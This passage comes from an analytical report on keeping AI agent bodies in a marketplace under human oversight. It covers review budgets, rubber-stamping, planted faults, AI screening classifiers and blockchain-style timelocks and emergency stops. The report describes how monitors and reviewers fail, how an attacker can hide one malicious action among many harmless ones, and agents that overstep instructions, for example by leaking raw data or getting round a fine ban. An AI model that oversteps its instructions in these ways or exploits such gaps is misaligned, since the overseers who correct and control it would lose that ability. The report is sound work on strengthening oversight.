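Naito warns that limiting the number of items encourages people to put more into each one. *V* then stays level while *L* rises. The European Patent Office charges extra for long lists of claims, the statements that define what a patent covers. After it introduced these fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In 2007, the American office limited the number of claims applicants could make as of right, but it dropped the rule in 2009 after a court challenge. Agents could respond to a cap on rules in the same way, so the body needs a length limit as well as the one-subject limit.

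### Comparing the remedies

A one-time cut in the review load or increase in human review capacity gives the company a fixed number of years before the load exceeds capacity. Slowing the load's growth or making capacity grow faster can give it much longer.

| Remedy | Effect in the marketplace | Level or growth |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Each new reviewer adds 30 hours a week | Level |
| AI assistance | A dispute might take ten minutes to review instead of 20 | Level |
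| Grouping similar disputes | Reviewers read a few disputes of each kind | Growth, if new kinds appear more slowly than new disputes |
| Reviewing rules instead of single rulings | All new rules take 150 hours, all disputes 11,700 | Growth, if the company limits the number of rules |
| A cap on output | The number of items needing review stops rising | Growth |
| Fees for review time | Agents or owners drop items worth less than the fee | Level, unless the fee rises with demand |

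AI assistance that halves review time is worth the same 2.6 years as doubling the staff. The saving may be less than half, because someone still has to explain the decision to the seller and arrange the refund, however quickly software finds the mistake. Naito also argues that a person who remains accountable must verify whatever the AI has checked, which would cancel most of the gain. That seems too strict, since reviewers can test an AI checker on a sample of its work, as they would a new colleague, and rely on it where it does well. But a checker that runs on the same model as the agents could miss the same errors, and reviewers might not notice them in the sample if they read it with the checker's help.

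Grouping works because most disputes resemble others. If software sorts the week's disputes into 120 kinds and reviewers read three of each, the work takes 120 hours. If trade doubles but the number of kinds rises only to 130, the work takes 130 hours. Grouping handles unusual cases poorly. The seller whose warehouse flooded would be in the late-delivery group with thousands of careless sellers, and a reviewer who read three cases from that group would probably never see that seller's case.

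Reviewing rules also takes far less time than reading every dispute, but a sound rule protects sellers only if the agents apply it as written. The company still needs enough audits to find out whether they do.

A money fee would do little to restrain the agents that write rules, because they would be spending the company's money. A weekly budget of review hours would restrain them, because they cannot buy more hours. Complicated rules should use more of the budget, and Naito suggests a way to estimate complexity without judging content. Software divides each countable feature of an item by the median for past items, counts any ratio below one as one, and multiplies the ratios. A rule twice as long as the median with three times as many exceptions would count as six ordinary rules and use four and a half hours of the budget. Nobody has shown that such a score predicts review time, but the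 company can check it against its own records and change the weights.

Institutions may need several remedies at once. In a 2023 proposal for the Hamilton Project, a US economic policy group, Frakes and Wasserman recommended that the patent office raise examination fees, limit repeat applications and give examiners more time for each application. Each examiner would then handle fewer applications, so the office can allow the extra time only if the other two measures reduce the number of applications or it hires more examiners. Frakes and Wasserman also wanted to abolish the fee applicants pay when the office grants a patent. An office that earns money from approvals has a reason to approve, and reviewers would have the same reason if their bonuses depended on how many rules they cleared.

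### A budget for the marketplace

The 379 hours of planned work will not all grow at the same rate.

| Work | Hours a week | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| New and expiring rules | 52.5 | The number of rules, which the company can cap |
| Lead appeals and checks on how agents apply them | 63 | New questions about what the rules mean |
| Appeals about facts | 180 | The number of disputes |
| Random and targeted audits | 83 | The company's own choice |

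The company could cover this work with three more reviewers, but all 13 would be busy 97% of the time. To stay near 85%, it needs to hire five, for a total of 15 reviewers and 450 hours of review capacity.

If disputes grow by 30% a year and everything else stays constant, appeals about facts will take 234 hours after one year and 304 after two, bringing the total to 433 and then 503. Even with the five new hires, the 15 reviewers will be fully occupied after about 15 months, and waits will become long well before that.

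The company could slow this growth by preventing factual disputes. For example, it could require sellers to deliver files through a system that records the time and checks that the file opens. Appeals about whether a file arrived late or corrupt would then be rare. But each such fix would reduce appeals only once, and the remaining appeals would keep growing with trade.

An automatic pause would protect the reviewers when prevention isn't enough. If the average wait for a human hearing passes ten working days, the marketplace could stop admitting new sellers and the body could stop proposing new rules until the wait falls. Managers who want the marketplace to grow would have a reason to pay for more reviewers. The wait is a better trigger than the number of appeals because it also rises when each appeal takes longer. Managers could shorten the wait by rushing the reviewers, so they must not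 control the time allowed per case. A competitor might also file weak appeals to trigger the pause, and the refundable appeal fee would be the main defence against that.

### Whether a cap wastes the agents' speed

The company uses agents because they are fast, and a cap appears to make them as slow as the people who check them. Avasthi (2026) made this objection to arXiv's limit. With AI tools, a researcher may get from a question to a result in days instead of months, but the number of papers that enter the record would depend on how many hours volunteers can spare.

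A cap needs to cover only the output that requires human review. In the marketplace, about 34,000 of the week's 35,000 disputes involve neither an appeal nor an audit, so the agents can decide them at any speed. The 120 minor rules also take effect at once. A cap would slow only the 80 rules a week that reviewers must consider, and urgent ones could still take effect before approval.

Removing the cap also does not increase the amount of reviewed output, because the reviewers still have only 300 hours. Without a cap, the extra rules take effect unread or get a few seconds of review each. Naito makes a similar point about patent offices and courts, which ration their attention when they have too much work, whether or not they admit it. An explicit limit at least lets people see what is waiting and argue about the order of review.

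The reply has a weakness, though, because output that nobody reviews in advance still creates review work later. The 180 hours of factual appeals come to about 18 seconds of human time per dispute the agents decide. Ten times as many disputes would bring 1,800 hours of appeals, so even these rulings eventually need a limit or a better way to prevent appeals. The reply also gives managers and agents a reason to argue that their output doesn't need review. People outside the body should therefore decide what needs review, and random audits should include the minor rules to check that they really are minor.

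More accurate agents would reduce reviewers' work only if their error rate fell faster than their output grew. In an example from Naito, applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves the error rate, and the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. The best candidates for uncapped output are tasks whose results a program can check. Reid and colleagues note that agents do well in software for this reason and struggle more in law, where a qualified person has to assess the answer. A marketplace could let agents issue any number of refunds for files that fail to open, since software can test the file, but people will still have to review whether a translation was good enough to deserve payment.

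## Preventing and detecting rubber-stamped approvals

Keeping the review load within the hours available gives reviewers time to be careful, but a reviewer who has 20 minutes for a dispute can still approve the outcome in 20 seconds.

### Why people approve without looking

People tend to accept what an automated system produces and discount evidence against it, which is called *automation bias*. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two resulting errors: people fail to act because the system raised no alarm (omission), or they follow its advice despite contrary evidence (commission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. If the marketplace's reviewers can approve a ruling with one click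 but must write a paragraph to reverse it, the company is encouraging approval. It could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases.

The agents are usually right, which can also make rubber-stamping harder to prevent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to help human judges who can see the output of an AI they know is usually correct. Reviewers could therefore read the evidence and record their own view before seeing the agents' ruling, at least in audits.

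It is unclear how strong automation bias is among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, which is encouraging for a company with trained reviewers.

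Experts can still miss errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Radiologists miss up to 30% of rare targets and baggage screeners up to 95%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Reading a dispute is unlike searching an X-ray, so these rates may not apply to reviewing rulings. But reviewers will also see few errors if only 1% of rulings are faulty.

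Repetition makes people less careful too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about the permission requests that AI agents send them. About a third of those who answered said they skim requests, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that agents lose their speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Marketplace reviewers who can see 90 cases waiting, or whose manager counts the cases they clear, have the same reason to hurry even when they have enough time.

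Warning people about the dangers may not help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% still often approve some type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. This link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve.

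### Giving reviewers the missing context

Sometimes a careful reviewer approves a harmful action because nothing on the screen shows the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a program called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains.

The harm may also lie in steps the agent took before it asked for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

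Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
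| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the results are also consistent with no effect. Even with the best display, participants approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all the requests were harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle rare faults.

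The marketplace could present its cases in the same way. Software could show how many sellers would have missed the deadline in past disputes at the top of a proposed refund rule. It could also show above a fine that this is the third penalty for the same late week. The software should take these facts from the logs, not from the agents' own summaries. Hossain and colleagues built their display on a record of what the agent did and ignored its own account. Their monitor still missed about 11% of violations in a separate test, and missed violations never appear in the display.

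### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise bad systems

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and objects to them on two grounds. The more familiar is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

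Green also objects that an oversight requirement can make matters worse. It reassures legislators and the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and it moves the blame for errors from the managers who chose the system to the employee who signed the decision. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for example, the state's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court worried about errors and bias in such scores, but its remedy depended on judges being able to correct them.

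In the marketplace, managers might answer every complaint about the agents' mistakes by pointing out that ten people can overturn any ruling. Green would have the managers fix the agents or stop using them. Green also wants government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Before the agent body starts work, a company could likewise measure how many faulty rulings its reviewers catch.

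Green's criticism applies to people who judge an algorithm's decisions one at a time. It applies less to caps and expiry dates, which limit a body even if nobody notices its errors. Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is also too broad, since Hossain and colleagues more than halved harmful approvals by changing what people saw. But Green is right that anyone who relies on human review should have to show that it works.

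### Anthropic's study of human approvals

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people stop dangerous agent actions. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) makes most of those approval decisions instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

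The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Usage data also suggests that people aren't looking closely. Users reject 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with, and many rejections may come from users who want a different approach. Still, the gap is another reason to show reviewers related rules together.

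Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a bad command could not hurt them. A command is also very different from a rule or a ruling. People usually decide on a command in seconds while doing something else, whereas the marketplace reviewers' whole job is to judge disputes. The 13.6% figure therefore poorly predicts how those reviewers would perform, but it shows how bad review can get when nobody measures it.

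The odds given for the audit of 450 disputes hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they read, so a low detection rate would undermine the audit. If a fault affects 1% of rulings and reviewers spot 13.6% of the faulty ones, each review has a 0.136% chance of revealing the fault. The chance that at least one of 450 reviews does so is 1 − 0.99864<sup>450</sup>, or 46%.

| Share of faulty rulings that reviewers recognise | Chance that 450 audits reveal a 1% fault |
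|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 13.6% | 46% |
| 5% | 20% |

A clean result is also less reassuring when reviewers miss faults. If they spot only 13.6% of faults, 450 audits could find none even if about 1,700 rulings a week were faulty, compared with about 230 if the reviewers were perfect.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they go, sending them more cases could make the whole system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guard program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score. It allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer, whose reliability is

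*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of actions the reviewer has already received and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. Up to *C*, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, their reliability drops by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%. With *C* = 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th action and 20% from the 65th onward.

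A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold for sending actions to the reviewer makes the guard less likely to miss a dangerous action but the reviewer more likely to approve one, so the best threshold is somewhere between the extremes.

| Actions before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Safest share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
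|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it in real reviewers. As Turan says, the finding that more review eventually lowers safety follows from that assumption. The formula has no term for rest, so a lunch break does not reduce a reviewer's modeled fatigue. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous, which is very different from the marketplace.

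Anthropic's results support a decline but suggest that it starts from a much lower level. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If marketplace reviewers performed that poorly from the start, sending them fewer cases would help only a little, and the company would first have to fix something else, such as the information they receive.

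In the model, an attacker can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones that the guard will send to the reviewer. With *C* = 25 and a guard that sends 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the attack has any chance. A seller who files trivial complaints to hide a damaging one would benefit from the same fatigue. The company can defend against this by limiting how many cases each reviewer handles in a day and scheduling the highest-stakes cases at the start of the shift.

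### Planting known faults

The most direct way to detect rubber-stamping is to put faulty cases in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an airport screening system, mandatory in many countries, that does this by adding a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately that the threat was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain.

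In the marketplace, someone outside the agent body could test reviewers by changing one fact in a sound ruling so that the outcome is wrong, such as moving a delivery time past the deadline in a case the seller won. If a reviewer approves the altered ruling, software must stop it from taking effect. The company should also plant some unusual but correct rulings, or reviewers could score well by rejecting anything odd.

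Ten planted faults a week would take the reviewers 200 minutes. If they catch 60 of the 100 they receive over ten weeks, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A single reviewer would have seen only about ten of them, and catching six of ten is consistent with a true rate from 26% to 88%. The results will therefore be useful for assessing the team long before they can justify disciplining any one reviewer.

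The company can also use the detection rate to correct its audit figures. If reviewers find faults in 2% of audited rulings but catch only 60% of planted ones, the real fault rate is about 3.3%, or higher if planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. If the planted faults appear at random points in the shift, the company can measure how the detection rate changes over the shift instead of assuming a fatigue curve.

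Planted faults can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback after each of these, students found a larger share of the Ts in the other 250. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on a platform where people label medical images, one in five of which showed a cancerous cell. People missed fewer of these cells when the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in a separate set of test images that came with feedback.

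This benefit has limits. When Becker's students had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Similarly, marketplace reviewers who keep seeing planted deadline errors may get better at catching those errors but not at spotting forged receipts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its title that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted faults are therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers than for improving them.

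The faults should also be spread throughout the week, because alertness may fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a hidden mistake came right after an obvious one, the programmers caught and fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a correct task came between the two, they did so in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that one obvious mistake will not keep reviewers careful for long.

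### Other signs of rubber-stamping

Time per decision is easy to record. In the same experiment, the programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although they presumably spent some of the extra time on repairs. Their confidence was much less informative, since they rated it at least four out of five in 34 of 43 failures.

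A very short review time, such as 40 seconds for a long rule, is good evidence that nobody read the case. Long review times prove little, because people leave windows open and will wait out any minimum that managers set. Counting clicks is also unreliable, because software that rewards activity could penalise people for reading. In one study, programmers who resolved a mistake spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 42.5% for those who missed it.

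Refusal rates are even harder to interpret, because they depend on how many cases should be refused. Suppose 1% of rulings are faulty. A reviewer who catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 2.1% of the sound ones will refuse about 3% overall. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 2.9% of the sound ones will also refuse about 3%. AgentCity's alert for panel members who approve more than 95% of items would flag both.

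A high refusal rate isn't proof of good review either. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight, although people often overrule algorithms that are right. Refusal rates are more useful for comparison. If software assigns cases at random and a reviewer refuses 4% in the morning but 1% in the afternoon, the reviewer's behavior has probably changed.

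The company can also have a second person review the same case without seeing the first person's decision. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If the first reviewer finds six faults, the second finds five and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. Together they found eight, so about two remain. This assumes that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's, but some faults are hard for everyone to find. With Anthropic's counts, treating the testers and the classifier as two reviewers gives an estimate of 143 × 937 / 137, or 978 dangerous commands, when there were actually 1,053.

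A second reviewer helps most if one objection is enough to hold a ruling. With three reviewers who each spot a fault with probability *p*, a majority spots it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. If *p* is 13.6%, the majority would catch only 5% of faults. If any one of them can hold the ruling, they would catch about 36%, again assuming their misses are unrelated. Epping and colleagues found the same problem in data from students who sorted images of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. Voting works better for deciding what to do about a fault that somebody has already found.

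Appeals can also help show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. If careful review removes bad rulings, appeals should succeed less often against rulings a person approved than against rulings nobody read. Among approved rulings, the comparison should include only those audited at random, because targeted audits cover unusually doubtful cases. With 100 random audits a week and 2% of rulings appealed, the company would have about 100 appeals against these rulings after a year. If a fifth of them succeed, the same share as for unread rulings, the reviewers are probably adding little. If none succeed, the appeal panel may be rubber-stamping too, so it should also be tested with planted cases.

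### Letting AI screen cases first

The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so a company may want an AI screen to check every case before a person does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. A fast filter checks each potentially harmful action and blocks any that are doubtful. A slower step then re-examines the blocked actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person.

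On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second step cut this to 0.4%. But in a test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second step raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

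The marketplace would have to make the same choice. With 35,000 disputes a week, a false alarm rate of 8.5% would send reviewers nearly 3,000 sound rulings, which would take about 990 hours to review. A rate of 0.4% would send them 140, which would take 47 hours, so a company short of reviewers will choose that setting even though it misses more unsound rulings.

Screening solves the problem of rare errors, but only for the cases it flags. Suppose 1% of rulings are faulty, the screen catches 89% of them, and its false alarm rate is 0.4%. About 69% of flagged rulings would then be faulty, but only one in 900 of the rulings that the screen passes would be. Reviewers auditing 450 of those passed rulings would have just a 39% chance of finding at least one faulty ruling, even if they recognised every fault.

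An AI screen achieves little if people approve the actions it flags. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided on every action and stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Another group saw only the ten actions that an AI screen flagged. These included all seven overreaching actions, but the group stopped 53.9% of them. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and stopped even fewer, mainly because most of the rules told the agent to ask and people then said yes. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in all three groups did.

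Anthropic's counts suggest the same weakness. Without knowing the classifier's verdicts, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. Requiring both to object would have stopped only 137 commands, fewer than the testers stopped alone. A flag in the marketplace should therefore hold the ruling automatically. A reviewer could release it only by giving a written reason, and a second person should check a sample of the releases.

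People may also come to depend on the screen. Once they know that software has checked a ruling, they have less reason to read it and get less practice at finding faults. Testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, even though they didn't know it had allowed them. Reviewers who did know might do worse. The marketplace should keep auditing a random sample of all rulings with the screen's verdict hidden, and plant faults of the kinds the screen is known to miss. It also can't assume the screen will stay as good as it was when first tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

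Reviewers should spend more of their audit time checking whether anyone authorised a severe penalty, even when the screen has passed it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up some code had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A marketplace screen could make the same mistake if it correctly rated a penalty as severe but treated a vague phrase in the charter as permission for it.

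## Using delays and emergency stops

A reviewer who spots a bad ruling has to act before it takes effect, but the marketplace's software moves money within seconds. A timelock delays the ruling so that people have time to respond, and a guardian can pause or cancel it during the delay.

Blockchain organisations are the best working precedent because software executes their votes, as it would execute an agent body's decisions. But most of their voters are people, and the organisations make far fewer decisions than the marketplace's 5,000 rulings a day. Their record is mostly about theft and faulty code, so it is less useful for judging how delays and emergency stops would work on decisions that are merely unfair.

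### From proposal to execution

A typical decision goes through five steps, although many organisations leave some of them out.

1. A member with enough tokens submits a proposal, which includes the code that will run if it passes.
2. Token-holders vote, usually over several days.
3. A successful proposal enters a timelock, where anyone can read it but nobody can run it yet.
4. During the delay, a guardian may cancel the proposal or pause the software it affects.
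5. When the delay ends, anyone can trigger the code, which runs without further approval.

The guardian is usually a group that shares a multisignature wallet, an account that can be used only when a set number of its key holders sign. Requiring more signatures makes the wallet harder to steal but slower to use. Suppose the group has five members, and each has a 70% chance of answering an emergency call within half an hour.

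| Signatures needed | Chance that enough guardians answer | Keys a thief must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 97% | 2 |
| 3 | 84% | 3 |
| 4 | 53% | 4 |
| 5 | 17% | 5 |

These odds hold only if the guardians' absences are unrelated, which they won't be if all five live in the same city and the call comes at 3 a.m. An organisation can also require more signatures for some powers than for others. It might require two for a pause, which is fairly easy to lift, and four to move money.

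### What four delays achieved

Compound, a lending service governed by its token-holders, put every change through two days' notice, a three-day vote and a two-day timelock, a week in total. In September 2021, an update to how it distributed its COMP tokens went through all three stages with a bug that nobody caught. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users had already claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth around $50 million, and that the loss could reach 280,000 tokens.

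Compound had no switch to stop the distribution, so the repair had to go through the same process. It took effect on 8 October, after a vote of 1,037,107 to 0, according to Compound's newsletter. By then the worst-case estimate had proved too low, because someone had triggered a routine transfer that sent about 200,000 more tokens to the faulty contract. No one had caught the mistake during the week's wait, and the same wait then prolonged the damage by delaying the repair.

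Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority execute a proposal immediately if it had been public for at least a day. On 17 April 2022, an attacker whose proposal had already waited that long borrowed about $1 billion to obtain enough votes, passed the proposal, emptied the project's funds and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) puts the loss at $182 million. The delay was in the wrong place because it gave people a day to read the proposal but no time to respond once the vote made the danger obvious.

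The attack on Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace, shows that reading a proposal may not be enough. In May 2023 its token-holders approved a proposal that its author had described as nearly the same as an earlier one. After the vote, the author deleted the code and put different code at the same address. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 held by everyone else. A timelock should therefore store a fingerprint of the code that people reviewed and run only code that matches it. In the marketplace, the fingerprint should also cover any lists and settings that a rule refers to, or agents could change what the rule does without changing its text.

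The last case is a dispute about what counts as an attack. In July 2024, a group of large Compound holders proposed moving 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. The proposal passed with about 52% of the vote. Opponents called it a raid on the treasury, but it had won under the organisation's own rules. Before the transfer took place, the group agreed to withdraw its proposal, and others backed a plan to share some of Compound's income with token-holders. The delay did not settle which side was right, but it was useful because the opponents were already watching and had something to offer.

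### Why somebody has to examine what is pending

A delay stops a faulty decision only if somebody examines the decision, recognises the fault and cancels it in time. Suppose reviewers examine 40% of pending rules, recognise 60% of the faulty ones they examine and cancel 90% of those before the deadline. The delay then stops about 22% of faulty rules. A longer delay that let them cancel every faulty rule they recognised would raise this only to 24%. Examining 80% of the rules with the same delay would raise it to 43%.

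A 24-hour timelock on every ruling in the marketplace would hold 5,000 rulings at any time. The ten reviewers could read only about 129 of them aday, even if they did nothing else. The rest would take effect a day later without any additional scrutiny.

The delay is more useful if the company involves people who have a reason to check the decisions. For example, when the agents fine a seller, the owner could receive a plain notice with a button to object, and an objection could put the fine on hold until a person has read the case. Software can also screen pending decisions, and its flags are much more useful before a payment than after it.

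Someone still has to pay for monitoring. The Security Alliance, a group of blockchain security specialists, runs a hotline for projects under attack. In May 2025, its responders helped Cork Protocol, a trading service, pause its remaining markets within about an hour of an alert, although the attacker had already emptied one market. *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the alliance is struggling to raise money. Every project benefits from shared monitoring, so each can hope that others will fund it. A company that runs its own marketplace can't expect others to fund this work and should include it in its review budget.

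### A fast path for repairs

After the Compound mistake, Tally, a newsletter about blockchain governance, described two ways to speed up repairs. A small group could bypass the vote, or the organisation could create a fast track with a shorter delay and a higher voting threshold. Beanstalk's emergency procedure was such a fast track, and its attacker used borrowed money to meet the higher threshold.

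It is safer to limit what a fast repair can do. The marketplace could let a reviewer immediately switch off a faulty rule or restore an earlier version that people had approved. Anything new would go through the ordinary procedure. The repair would lapse after 72 hours unless the reviewers ratified it, like an instrument under Britain's made affirmative procedure.

Even switching something off can hurt people who depend on it. Compound's first emergency proposal would have disabled token claims, which would also have affected other services built on Compound. Its sponsors cancelled that proposal, and the one that passed let claims continue for users unaffected by the mistake. The marketplace should record which rules depend on which others, so a reviewer can see what switching something off will break.

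Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has a 12-member Security Council for emergencies, and any nine members can change the network's core software without a vote or a delay. In October 2025, the council fixed a software flaw about two hours after learning of it (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025). The following May, it took about 66 hours to fix a flaw in the timelock itself (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). No money was at risk in either case, so the council may have seen little need to hurry in May. The second flaw is a good reason to have a separate repair path, since an ordinary repair would have to go through the broken timelock.

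Having no way to make repairs is worse. Nobody can change the contracts that hold Tornado Cash users' money, and White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Ethereum Foundation researchers now consider the cryptography behind these contracts broken. The contracts held about $491 million at the time of the warning, and the foundation could only tell users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks.

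### How quickly guardians respond

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and found 52 emergency interventions with reliable details.

| Who could stop the system | Cases | Typical time to contain the damage | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council or committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

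Different types of guardian handled different kinds of cases, so the last column doesn't show that slower guardians are better. There were only five votes, and they mostly dealt with recovering money that somebody else had already frozen. Key holders handled most of the fast attacks, where much of the money had often gone before anyone could act. The times are more useful, although 52 selected cases can't show how often guardians fail to respond at all.

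A late stop can still work if people can reverse what has happened. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether, which issues a token worth one dollar, froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and another issuer, Circle, froze $823 million three minutes later. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) puts the total frozen within an hour of the alarm at more than $2.3 billion. The issuers were too late to prevent the theft, but they could still block their tokens in the thieves' accounts. About $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. For the marketplace, keeping payments provisional may therefore be more useful than having a faster guardian.

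An emergency stop also has to block indirect ways of doing what it forbids. When thieves attacked the exchange Balancer in November 2025, some of the stolen money was on a blockchain run by Sonic Labs, which froze the suspected accounts within two hours. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money escaped anyway, because the freeze blocked direct transfers but not transfers that the thieves had authorised another account to make. Similarly, an agent body that people have barred from issuing fines could still collect money by charging "relisting fees".

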